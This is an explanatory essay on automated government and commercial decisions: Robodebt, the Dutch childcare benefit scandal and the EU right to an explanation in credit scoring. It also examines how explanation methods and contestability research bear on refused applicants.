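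The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Royal Commission found that pressure to deliver savings spread down through both departments. The scheme went ahead even though the officials who designed it knew that its formula used averaging and had already been told of the legal problem.

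The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. In March 2026 it found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while preparing the proposal in 2015, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. It referred neither official for prosecution, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

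### Why the warnings did not stop the scheme

By the end of 2016 critics were publicly questioning the accuracy and legality of averaging, so the formula was by then largely public. The Department of Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it.

According to the Royal Commission, officials falsely told the Ombudsman that the Department of Social Services had dropped its legal objection because the plan had changed since 2014. They also supplied a new legal opinion, which the Commission considered incorrect and the result of pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become clear, but the scheme continued for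 almost three more years.

Recipients were also winning appeals. By 30 May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases. Murphy observed that the government could have followed these rulings or, if it disagreed, asked a court to decide. It did neither. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, and the Royal Commission found that avoiding such appeals shielded the government from bad publicity, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. Later recipients therefore had to argue the same point, usually without knowing that others had won.

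The official in charge of internal reviews admitted that she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). According to a government summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal services should have provided a check on the scheme, but none of them hindered it.

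### From refunds to a second settlement

The scheme ended when a court was about to consider its legality. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded a test case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, accepting that its information could not establish the debt. In May 2020 it promised to refund everyone who had repaid a debt based on averaging.

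A class action begun in the same month as the Amato concession sought further compensation. The parties settled for A$112 million, and Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. The claimants had also alleged that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Murphy saw little evidence of that, and said one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation.

The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove it, claimants must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that the official also knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, the harm it would probably cause. Two former claimants applied to reopen the first settlement, and the government agreed to a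 second one before the appeal was heard.

Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. It pays nothing to people whose debts were calculated from income records they sent in reply to a letter.

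Payment is slow. The fixed payments are expected to finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, according to estimates given to the court. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people were expecting compensation. Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 so that they would not lose part of the money to tax or benefit cuts (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that helped fund the litigation is appealing over the A$35 million Beach awarded it, according to Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

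Robodebt was meant to save A$1.7 billion, but SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts its total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements.

### The Dutch risk model and its use of nationality

Dutch childcare benefit covers most of the fees for parents on low incomes. The tax administration pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settles the account after the year ends, so small errors are routine. The administration used an algorithm only to help decide which parents to check, not to set the amount they had to repay. Many accounts of the scandal nevertheless blame the algorithm for the harm.

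Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the algorithm, which the tax administration introduced in 2013. It was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, gave each new application a risk score, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The official saw the score but received no reasons for it.

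In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax administration had broken the law by using nationality to search for organised fraud and by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it should have deleted them. In 2018 those records still covered about 1.4 million people. The authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million in December 2021.

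Explainability would have helped here. A published list of features would have revealed that the model used nationality, and a feature attribution could have shown the reviewing official how much nationality had raised a score. Amsterdam's Smart Check, built later, left nationality out. But a fairer model would have changed which parents officials checked, and those parents would have faced the same demands.

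Officials suspected some parents without using the model. In 2014 a fraud team investigated a childcare agency in Eindhoven, and officials stopped the benefits of its customers as a group. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and found it disproportionately harsh.

### Full repayment for a small error

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax administration treated them as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

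Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the benefit covers 90%. The family receives €9,000 and should pay €1,000, but can prove payment of only €800. A proportionate rule would recognise €9,800 of costs and set the benefit at 90% of that, or €8,820, so the family would repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it had to repay the full €9,000, 50 times as much. Officials could apply the rule to several years at once, and some families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros.

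This rule is even simpler than Robodebt's division, and a parent could understand it. But a full explanation would have helped a Dutch parent less than the casual worker in Australia, who could have pointed to a false statement about her income. A parent who was €200 short had no factual error to point to. The parent's objection was that the penalty was disproportionate, and the courts rejected that argument for years.

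### Officials, courts and parliament

Two parliamentary inquiries examined how this went on for so long. The first, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax administration, ministers, the administrative courts and parliament.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax administration, advised in a memo that the agency had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. As in Australia, an internal lawyer had identified the problem years before the government admitted it.

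The Australian tribunal had repeatedly ruled against averaging, but the Dutch Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required full repayment. It changed course only in October 2019, when it ruled that the tax administration could take proportionality into account. In a 2021 review, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

Parliament had passed the strict law. After news broke in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits, many of its members also demanded a tougher approach to fraud. The second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), examined a longer period and several kinds of benefit. It found failures in all three branches of the state and warned that similar scandals could happen again.

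The Dutch government offered every recognised victim at least €30,000, with more for those who could show larger losses. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by early 2025. By the end of that year, the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, though many were still waiting for a full settlement. The minimum payment is far higher than Australia's fixed A$1,750, but assessing individual losses has taken years in both countries.

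### Seeing a system without power over it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing a system does not give people power over it. Publicity can shame an organisation into changing only if the organisation is vulnerable to shame. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which fit these cases. Transparency can burden individuals with finding information, interpreting it and acting on it, when they may have little time or influence. Organisations can also disclose material in ways that conceal what matters. Ananny and Crawford suggest examining the people and institutions around the software as well as the software itself.

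Robodebt in 2017 is strong evidence for their view. The scheme continued even though journalists, recipients and tribunal members could all see what income averaging did. The human services minister responded to criticism by using information about recipients in the media, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) raises a related doubt about accountability, which many people regard as the key to governing AI. Being accountable means answering to someone according to some standard, so holding people accountable can show whether they met a standard but not what the standard should be. Lechterman points out that officials who faithfully serve a genocidal regime are in many respects accountable. Accountability can also be uneven. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the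 governments that authorise it but much less so to the people whose lives its decisions change.

Before October 2019, a Dutch official who reclaimed €9,000 over a missing €200 was applying the law as the highest court read it. An auditor who checked only for compliance would have approved the demand, so somebody had to argue that the rule itself was unjust. Robodebt was an easier case, because the law already required officials to use actual fortnightly income rather than an average. Lechterman accepts that accountability can expose and discourage obvious wrongs even where people disagree about deeper principles, and income averaging was one of those wrongs.

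Exposing the formula did help recipients win. Once a tribunal member could see that the A$1,000 in each fortnight was only an average, the government had no other evidence for the debt. The same flaw decided the Amato case. Neither the tribunal cases nor Amato required an expert to examine a complex model. Recipients needed to know how the department had calculated the debt and to reach someone with the authority to cancel it. The tribunal could cancel one debt at a time, while a court case threatened the whole scheme.

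Secrecy delayed that outcome, though by 2017 the important secrets were the 2014 legal advice and the tribunal's unpublished rulings, and no longer the formula. That year Justin Warren, a technology expert, requested documents about the scheme's origins under freedom of information law. The tribunal eventually ordered the release of only one of the twelve in dispute, according to the Grata Fund, which supports public-interest litigation. The Royal Commission later made such material public, which led to a settlement nearly five times the size of the first. Dutch parents met similar obstacles, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

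The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and open their algorithms to independent experts. Others would require officials to attach relevant legal advice to Cabinet proposals, oblige departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and make important first-tier tribunal rulings public. If those rules had applied in 2015, Cabinet would have read the warning that income averaging needed new legislation, and a recipient disputing a debt in 2017 could have cited the earlier rulings.

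## A refused phone contract and the European right to an explanation

The Robodebt commission could only recommend that Australian departments explain automated decisions in plain language. People in the European Union already have an enforceable right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case on that right began when an Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month phone contract with a woman whom the courts call CK, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it.

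### A good score and a refusal

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and the authority ordered the agency to provide it. The agency challenged the order, arguing that its method was a trade secret, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union judgment that later settled the law. The agency had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was too little for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

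That ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had supplied no further information since the ruling. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court noticed that the information she had received didn't match the profile behind the refusal. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion as an adviser to the EU court, the information gave her a particularly high credit rating, but the profile showed no creditworthiness at all.

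An invented example shows how both ratings could come from the same data. Suppose an agency rates four facts about a person from 0 to 100. She gets 90, 85 and 80 on three of them, but only 25 for her address. With equal weights, her score is

(90 + 85 + 80 + 25) ÷ 4 = 70

Suppose the score sent to the phone company gives the address a weight of 70% and the other facts 10% each:

0.1 × (90 + 85 + 80) + 0.7 × 25 = 43

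If the company accepts anyone with 50 or more, she passes easily on the first score and fails on the second. She would learn nothing about why the company refused her from an explanation of the first score, however accurate. The Austrian courts were left to find out whether something like this happened to CK.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. CK would also need at least 25 comparable profiles from about the same time to check that the formula was the real one, by testing whether it reproduced other people's scores. Those profiles contained other people's personal data, and the formula was the supposed trade secret. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the EU court what the agency had to disclose.

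### When a score counts as a decision

The EU court paused CK's case until it had decided another one, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An agency could argue that it only calculates a score and that the lender makes the decision. The lender could reply that one of its employees decided. The applicant might then face a lender that could not explain the score and an agency that denied making the decision.

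On 7 December 2023 the court closed most of this gap. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. An agency in Dun & Bradstreet's position therefore cannot avoid explaining its score by saying that the phone company made the decision. But a company that really weighs the score against other evidence may still fall outside the rule, and an applicant will rarely know how much weight the company gave the score.

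### What the agency had to explain

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in CK's case that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation, which largely ended the long dispute over whether that right exists. The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data were used and how. If CK's "equal weighting" score differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency had to explain the difference.

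The court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Operators must explain their systems even when those systems are complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In the invented example, an address rating of 35 instead of 25 would have raised the second score to exactly 50. From this, the applicant could see how much her address mattered, which the phrase "equal weighting" had hidden.

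An agency that claims the disputed information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that no member country may decide the outcome in advance.

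CK therefore had a right to a true explanation, but no automatic right to the material she would need to test it. A consumer-law commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), calls the ruling significant but only a first step, since consumers still cannot demand the weights directly. The arrangement is sensible if the authority or court checks the formula against real scores, as the Vienna court's expert proposed. If they only read the agency's description, another mismatch like CK's could go unnoticed. The judgment did not decide her dispute, which went back to Vienna more than five years after she had won the ruling she was trying to enforce.

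### Three rights to an explanation

Two newer laws contain similar rights. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers loans and other credit to consumers, and the AI Act covers a list of sensitive uses of AI, including credit scoring, hiring and welfare.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone whose personal data is used in such a decision | Consumers whose creditworthiness a lender assesses | People affected by decisions that use a listed high-risk AI system, except in critical infrastructure |
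| What triggers the right | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | An assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the system's output, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What must be explained | The logic involved, its significance and the expected consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
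| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, with the limits described below |

The directive has the lowest threshold, because a borrower need only show that the decision involved automated processing, not that a machine made it or that the lender relied strongly on a score. Borrowers can also give the lender their view and ask it to review the decision. But CK would probably not have benefited, because the directive's definition of credit excludes ordinary contracts for a continuing service paid for in instalments.

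Article 86 also applies when a human made the decision. It would fit the Amsterdam case better than the GDPR, because an employee took every decision after Smart Check had flagged an application. But it requires less explanation of the system itself. An organisation might describe the system's role in the procedure without saying how the system reached its output. Article 86 also applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that it therefore does not cover credit scoring at all. That seems right for consumer loans, where the directive applies. It is less clear for a phone contract if an employee genuinely weighed the score, since the other two laws might then give the customer no right to an explanation.

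### Whether the 2026 amendment postponed Article 86

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act, partly because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026.

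The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation amends Articles 77 and 95 but nothing between them. Article 86 therefore kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and is formally in force.

In practice, few people can rely on the right to an explanation yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. The text does not settle whether Article 86 can apply before those rules do. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to a list that already exists, and that lawmakers could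 have postponed the article by name.

The amended Article 111 is a more lasting obstacle. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act will bind its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Operators include the organisations that use a system, which owe explanations under Article 86. A lender that starts using a scoring model in 2026 and never significantly redesigns it could therefore escape Article 86 indefinitely. New copies of the model are also exempt as long as its design stays the same. Public authorities, however, must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. These rules do not affect rights under the GDPR, so someone in CK's position can still use the 2025 judgment.

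### Why people might be owed reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a moral argument for such laws in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She starts from the view that people have a right when an interest of theirs is important enough to justify imposing duties on others. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. People need to know the rules to plan ahead, such as by correcting a record before applying for something. After a bad decision, they need to know what happened to object and hold someone responsible. If an institution's rules are opaque, people can't plan or object in these ways, however capable they are.

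The argument is strongest for institutions that have power over people and that people cannot easily leave, such as a welfare office. A customer refused by one phone company can try another, but if several companies buy scores from the same agency, CK would have the same rating at each of them.

Vredenburgh thinks people are owed an account of how an institution's rules produced their outcome and of what justifies those rules. Most technical explanations don't include the justification. If the applicant is told that an address rating of 35 would have been enough, she learns the cause of the refusal. She also has an interest in knowing why the agency thinks her address is evidence of her ability to pay €10.

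Vredenburgh's argument depends on the benefits of explanation outweighing its drawbacks, which include revealing business methods and perhaps giving up some accurate but opaque models. She considers these drawbacks tolerable. Kroll, who rejects an individual right to explanation, would put the effort into testing systems and recording how organisations designed them. The two positions are compatible, since a test across thousands of people can protect CK from a biased score but does not let her argue her own case.

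### Explanation and legal justification

Górski argues that purely technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction" that satisfies the law on paper without helping anyone. The argument rests on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and the reasons that support it. We ask a judge for the facts, the law and an argument that leads from them to the judgment, not for a report of which neurons fired during the trial. In Górski's view, feature attributions are closer to the report of neurons than to the judge's reasons.

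Courts use experts much as banks use credit agencies. A Polish judge who relies on an expert still has to give reasons, and cannot just write that the expert has decided the case. Górski thinks a bank should meet the same standard by setting out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connecting them in an argument that the applicant and a supervisor can follow.

Technical explanations can also mislead. A model may give income half of the weight across all applicants, while one person's refusal depends on their credit history. Yet courts in Amsterdam and Austria have sometimes accepted overall weights as a sufficient explanation. In studies by Górski and colleagues, participants were unsure how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Those studies mostly involved lawyers and legal or tax material, so they are only indirect evidence about loan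 applicants.

One of Górski's examples suggests that "fiction" is too strong. A 55-year-old might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the bank would have approved anyone aged 50 or under. This is a purely technical statement, but a lawyer could use it to argue age discrimination.

A legal justification can also be a fiction, because someone can write respectable reasons for almost any refusal after a model has made it on other grounds. Górski suggests that language models could draft such justifications, but acknowledges that they sometimes present falsehoods as fact. The EU court's phrase "actually applied" guards against this by tying the reasons to what the system did. An adequate answer would then state that the address carried 70% of the weight and explain why the law allows it to. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, lenders must assess people on relevant and accurate information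 about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may use only what is necessary and proportionate. A lender would find it hard to defend a 70% weight for an address on those terms, and might also struggle to defend using "years at current address".

Courts do not have to accept such a broad reading of the right, and other scholars have called similar interpretations "creative", but it has some official support. European guidelines on the GDPR advise organisations to tell people why they consider each category of data relevant, and Górski reports that Berlin's data protection authority already requires a justification.

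### How well the technical methods fit the law

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, asked which methods could best supply the technical half. They read Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful to the model, stable and short. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on features of each quality, converted the ratings to a scale that ends at 1, and averaged the three results. Their ratings give these scores for the methods already described, with a program called DiCE representing counterfactuals:

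| Method | Faithful | Stable | Short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

SHAP came first of the ten. DiCE got only 1 out of 5 for giving similar explanations in similar cases, because it starts its search for counterfactuals at random, so two runs can give the same person different advice. This is awkward because the EU court recommended counterfactual explanations. The problem concerns complex models; with a short formula like the one in the invented example, an agency can calculate the exact change required.

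The scores are judgements drawn from earlier research. ChatGPT proposed the first set, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one. They warn that a high score does not prove that a method complies with the law. All three qualities concern the explanation and its relation to the model, so a method could score a perfect 1.0 by giving a faithful, stable and short explanation that a model refused someone because of a feature it should never have used.

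### A thousand accurate letters

The three European rights share a limit that better explanations cannot remove. Each belongs to one person and concerns one decision.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a phone contract, 3,000 of them from migrant families. The company refuses 1,000 people, 500 from migrant families and 500 others. Each of them asks for an explanation and gets an accurate letter saying that a better address rating would have changed the result. Even someone who collected all 1,000 letters and knew each person's background would find an even split. A pattern appears only after counting the people who were accepted, who had no reason to ask for a letter:

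- migrant families: 500 ÷ 3,000 = 16.7% refused
- everyone else: 500 ÷ 7,000 = 7.1% refused

The company refuses people from migrant families more than twice as often as others. The 25 comparison profiles that the Vienna expert wanted could help to check a formula, but they would not have shown this difference either, because at these rates 25 applications would include only two or three refusals.

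An individual right can still start an investigation. If many people who were refused mention their address, a journalist or consumer group may wonder why. But someone then has to obtain the figures for everyone, including data on migration background that the company may not hold, and decide whether the difference is justified.

### What EU law offers groups

Data protection authorities can do part of this. They can demand access to all the personal data and information they need, and can restrict or ban the processing. The GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and allows member states to let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation.

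A 2020 directive on representative actions goes further for consumers. Approved bodies, such as consumer associations, can ask a court to stop a company from breaking certain EU laws and to order compensation or other redress for everyone affected. These laws include the GDPR and, since 27 July 2026, the AI Act. The directive protects people as consumers, so it would help people refused a phone contract but generally not job applicants or people on benefits.

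Discrimination law deals with the group difference itself. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers goods and services as well as employment. It prohibits seemingly neutral practices that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless those practices serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove there was none. Refusal rates could supply such facts, but an explanation of one person's score usually could not.

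Since the 2026 amendment, public bodies that enforce equality law can get documents about an AI system through the authority that supervises the AI Act. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask that authority to arrange a technical test of a high-risk system. They may have little to request until December 2027, because the sections that require most of the documents have been postponed.

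The European Union also removed a legal obstacle to finding bias. Companies that build or use any AI system may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct discrimination. The phone company could therefore lawfully measure its refusal rates by ethnic origin, under strict safeguards. The new article states that this permission creates no obligation to check for bias.

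## What refused applicants and reviewing officials can do with an explanation

Suppose the lender that scores income, missed payments and years at an address gives a refused applicant a perfect explanation. The lender tells her that she scored 7 and needed 8, and that either €5,000 more income or one more year at her address would have been enough. She could accept the decision and change her circumstances, for instance by finding a better-paid job, which researchers call recourse. Or she could argue that the refusal was wrong and ask the lender to reverse it, which is contestation.

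Research on explanation methods has mostly focused on recourse. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to define contestation as precisely as recourse has been defined. They think researchers have neglected contestation mainly because it had no formal definition, but also because lenders and employers have little reason to supply evidence against their own decisions.

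In their account, successful recourse changes both the decision and the outcome it is meant to predict, so the applicant gets the loan and then repays it. Of the lender's two suggestions, a higher income would probably make her better able to repay, but another year in the same flat might change only her score.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that recourse and contestation also need different information. Advice on recourse should concern things the applicant can change. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know whether her age or ethnic origin, which she can't change, made a difference. Recourse also assumes that the two sides cooperate, with the applicant trusting the decision and following the advice. In contestation they are opponents, and the institution may prefer that she never finds the mistake.

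### Three standards for one refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues determine when a refusal is wrong by comparing the lender's decision with two better ones. Suppose the lender wants to lend to anyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying, and the model converts the applicant's score of 7 into an 88% chance.

| Decision | What it depends on | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether the person really has the property that matters to the decision-maker | Lend if she would in fact repay |
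| Epistemically correct | The true probability of that property among people with the same features | Lend if more than 90% of people with her income, payment record and time at an address repay |
| Actual | The model's estimate of that probability, from the data on file | Refuse, because the estimate is 88% |

In symbols, x stands for her true features, p(x) for the true probability and τ for the threshold. The epistemically correct decision is to lend if

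p(x) > τ

The lender has only an estimated probability, p̂, and recorded features, x̃, which may contain errors. It lends if

p̂(x̃) > τ

If 93% of people like her repay, the model's estimate is too low and the refusal is epistemically incorrect. If only 85% do, the refusal is epistemically correct because her features support it, but it is still normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. Any lender that relies on probabilities will make some mistakes of this second kind, and its threshold determines how many.

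### Why explanations show only that the model errs nearby

Supporters of explanation hope people will notice when a model conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such conflicts and assume, generously, that common sense is right each time.

People usually expect near-identical applicants to get the same answer. A counterfactual can describe someone just like the refused applicant, except with two years at the address, whom the lender would approve. If the two deserve the same answer, the lender is wrong about one of them, but that may be the other person. In an example close to the one in the paper, two people have true chances of repaying of 20% and 26%, and the lender's threshold for approval is 50%. The model doubles both figures to 40% and 52%, so the lender refuses the first person and approves the second. The refused person has found a real inconsistency,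 but both should have been refused.

An explanation can show that a model's decisions plainly conflict with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no questions, on the records of 1,000 German borrowers. It rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382, although asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances. The researchers had set no limit on the tree's growth, and it was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. The applicant would have excellent reason to distrust the model, but still no proof that someone with her features should get the loan.

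LIME's simple local formula can reveal a feature that pushes in the wrong direction, but this is even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. Suppose the people most similar to an applicant have true chances between 50% and 70%, and the model ranks them backwards, giving nearly 100% to the weakest and about 60% to the strongest. The estimates are badly wrong, but they all clear a threshold of 50%, as they should, so the model makes no wrong decisions about that group.

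The third method, Anchors, looks for a rule that almost guarantees the model's answer for similar people. For the refused applicant, such a rule might be "income of €30,000 or less and under two years at the address". Suppose that people with no missed payments and at least 18 months at an address should get loans. Someone with an income of €30,000, no missed payments and exactly 18 months at an address would score 7.5, so the lender would wrongly refuse that person. But the applicant has only one year at her address, so this principle does not cover her.

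If the sound principle did cover her, the refusal itself would be wrong, but she could show this from the principle and the refusal letter, without the Anchors rule. The general conclusion therefore still holds. These methods can show that a model errs somewhere near a person, but nearly every model errs somewhere, so a lender can admit this and still stand by its decision.

### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

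Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data and overlooked facts.

Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that predict equally well overall but disagree about individuals. The lender's formula might have a rival that performs just as well:

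2.5 × income − 3 × missed payments + 0.5 × years at current address

With the same pass mark of 8, this formula gives the applicant 7.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 8 and approves her. Now suppose the lender trains 100 such models, of which 60 refuse her and 40 approve her. If she should get the loan, 60% of the models are wrong about her, and if she should not, 40% are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong:

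chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement among the grounds for reversing a decision. That seems a little strong, because the 40% describes the process of picking a model, and the refusal could still be right. But a lender that could as easily have picked a model with the opposite answer has little basis for insisting on the refusal, so the applicant has a good claim to have a person review the decision afresh.

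Her case is simpler if the lender's data are wrong. If the lender recorded one year at her address and she can prove two, her score is 6 + 2 = 8 and she passes. The lender could reject this argument only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and try corrected values in the model.

A counterfactual is an unreliable way to find such errors. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses a customer a mortgage because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. She would notice the error if the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, since hers is already below it. But the bank might instead tell her about a different change that would have got her the mortgage. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would work every time.

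Overlooked facts are those the model never considered, such as that the applicant had lived at her previous address for ten years and moved for a permanent job. Here Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the principle that a judgement should use all the available evidence. They prove that an ideal predictor with extra features makes, on average, no more mistakes than one without them. Lenders don't have an ideal predictor for every fact an applicant might mention, so she would have to persuade someone that her ten years at that address matter. The lender would also have to allow for applicants mostly volunteering facts that help their case.

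An explanation can at least tell a refused applicant which facts to raise. Huang and Grote describe a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to have chronic fatigue. A counterfactual shows that the rating depends on his diet, presumably because vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the usual pattern does not fit him. The counterfactual doesn't prove the model wrong, but without it he might never have thought to mention his diagnosis. To see that the diagnosis matters, he also needs to know a fair amount about nutrition and blood.

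Freiesleben and colleagues say that European data protection law arguably already gives people rights to all this evidence. They concede that providing it would be expensive, since a lender would have to train many models to the same standards, risk exposing business secrets and answer every submission. But they reply that an organisation that can't support people in contesting a decision should perhaps not automate it.

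### A framework tied to the lender's own aims

This approach is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender will find it hard to dismiss an argument that rests on its own principles. But the applicant can't use the approach to challenge those principles, because "normatively correct" here means correct by the decision-maker's aims, whatever their moral worth.

When the hospital score passes over a very ill patient who would cost little, the hospital's aim determines whether new evidence of illness matters. The evidence could overturn the decision if the aim was to find patients with the greatest needs, but it would be irrelevant if the aim was to find expensive patients, because the decision would then be correct. An institution that can redefine its aim after a complaint can therefore make almost any decision count as correct.

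The lender's use of addresses raises the same difficulty. If people with short address histories do repay less often, refusing a recent migrant may be epistemically correct, and none of the three kinds of evidence would let the migrant object to the use of address history itself. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their standard becomes problematic when the data reflect discrimination, and they leave existing research on fairness to address ethical objections.

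Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people affected by decisions see a decision system as expressing the intentions and values of the institution behind it. They therefore ask for a justification as well as a description of how the system reached its result.

Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to trigger a review, which is less than would be needed to overturn a decision. A counterfactual such as "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" meets this standard, even if the prediction was accurate and other changes would also have led to an interview.

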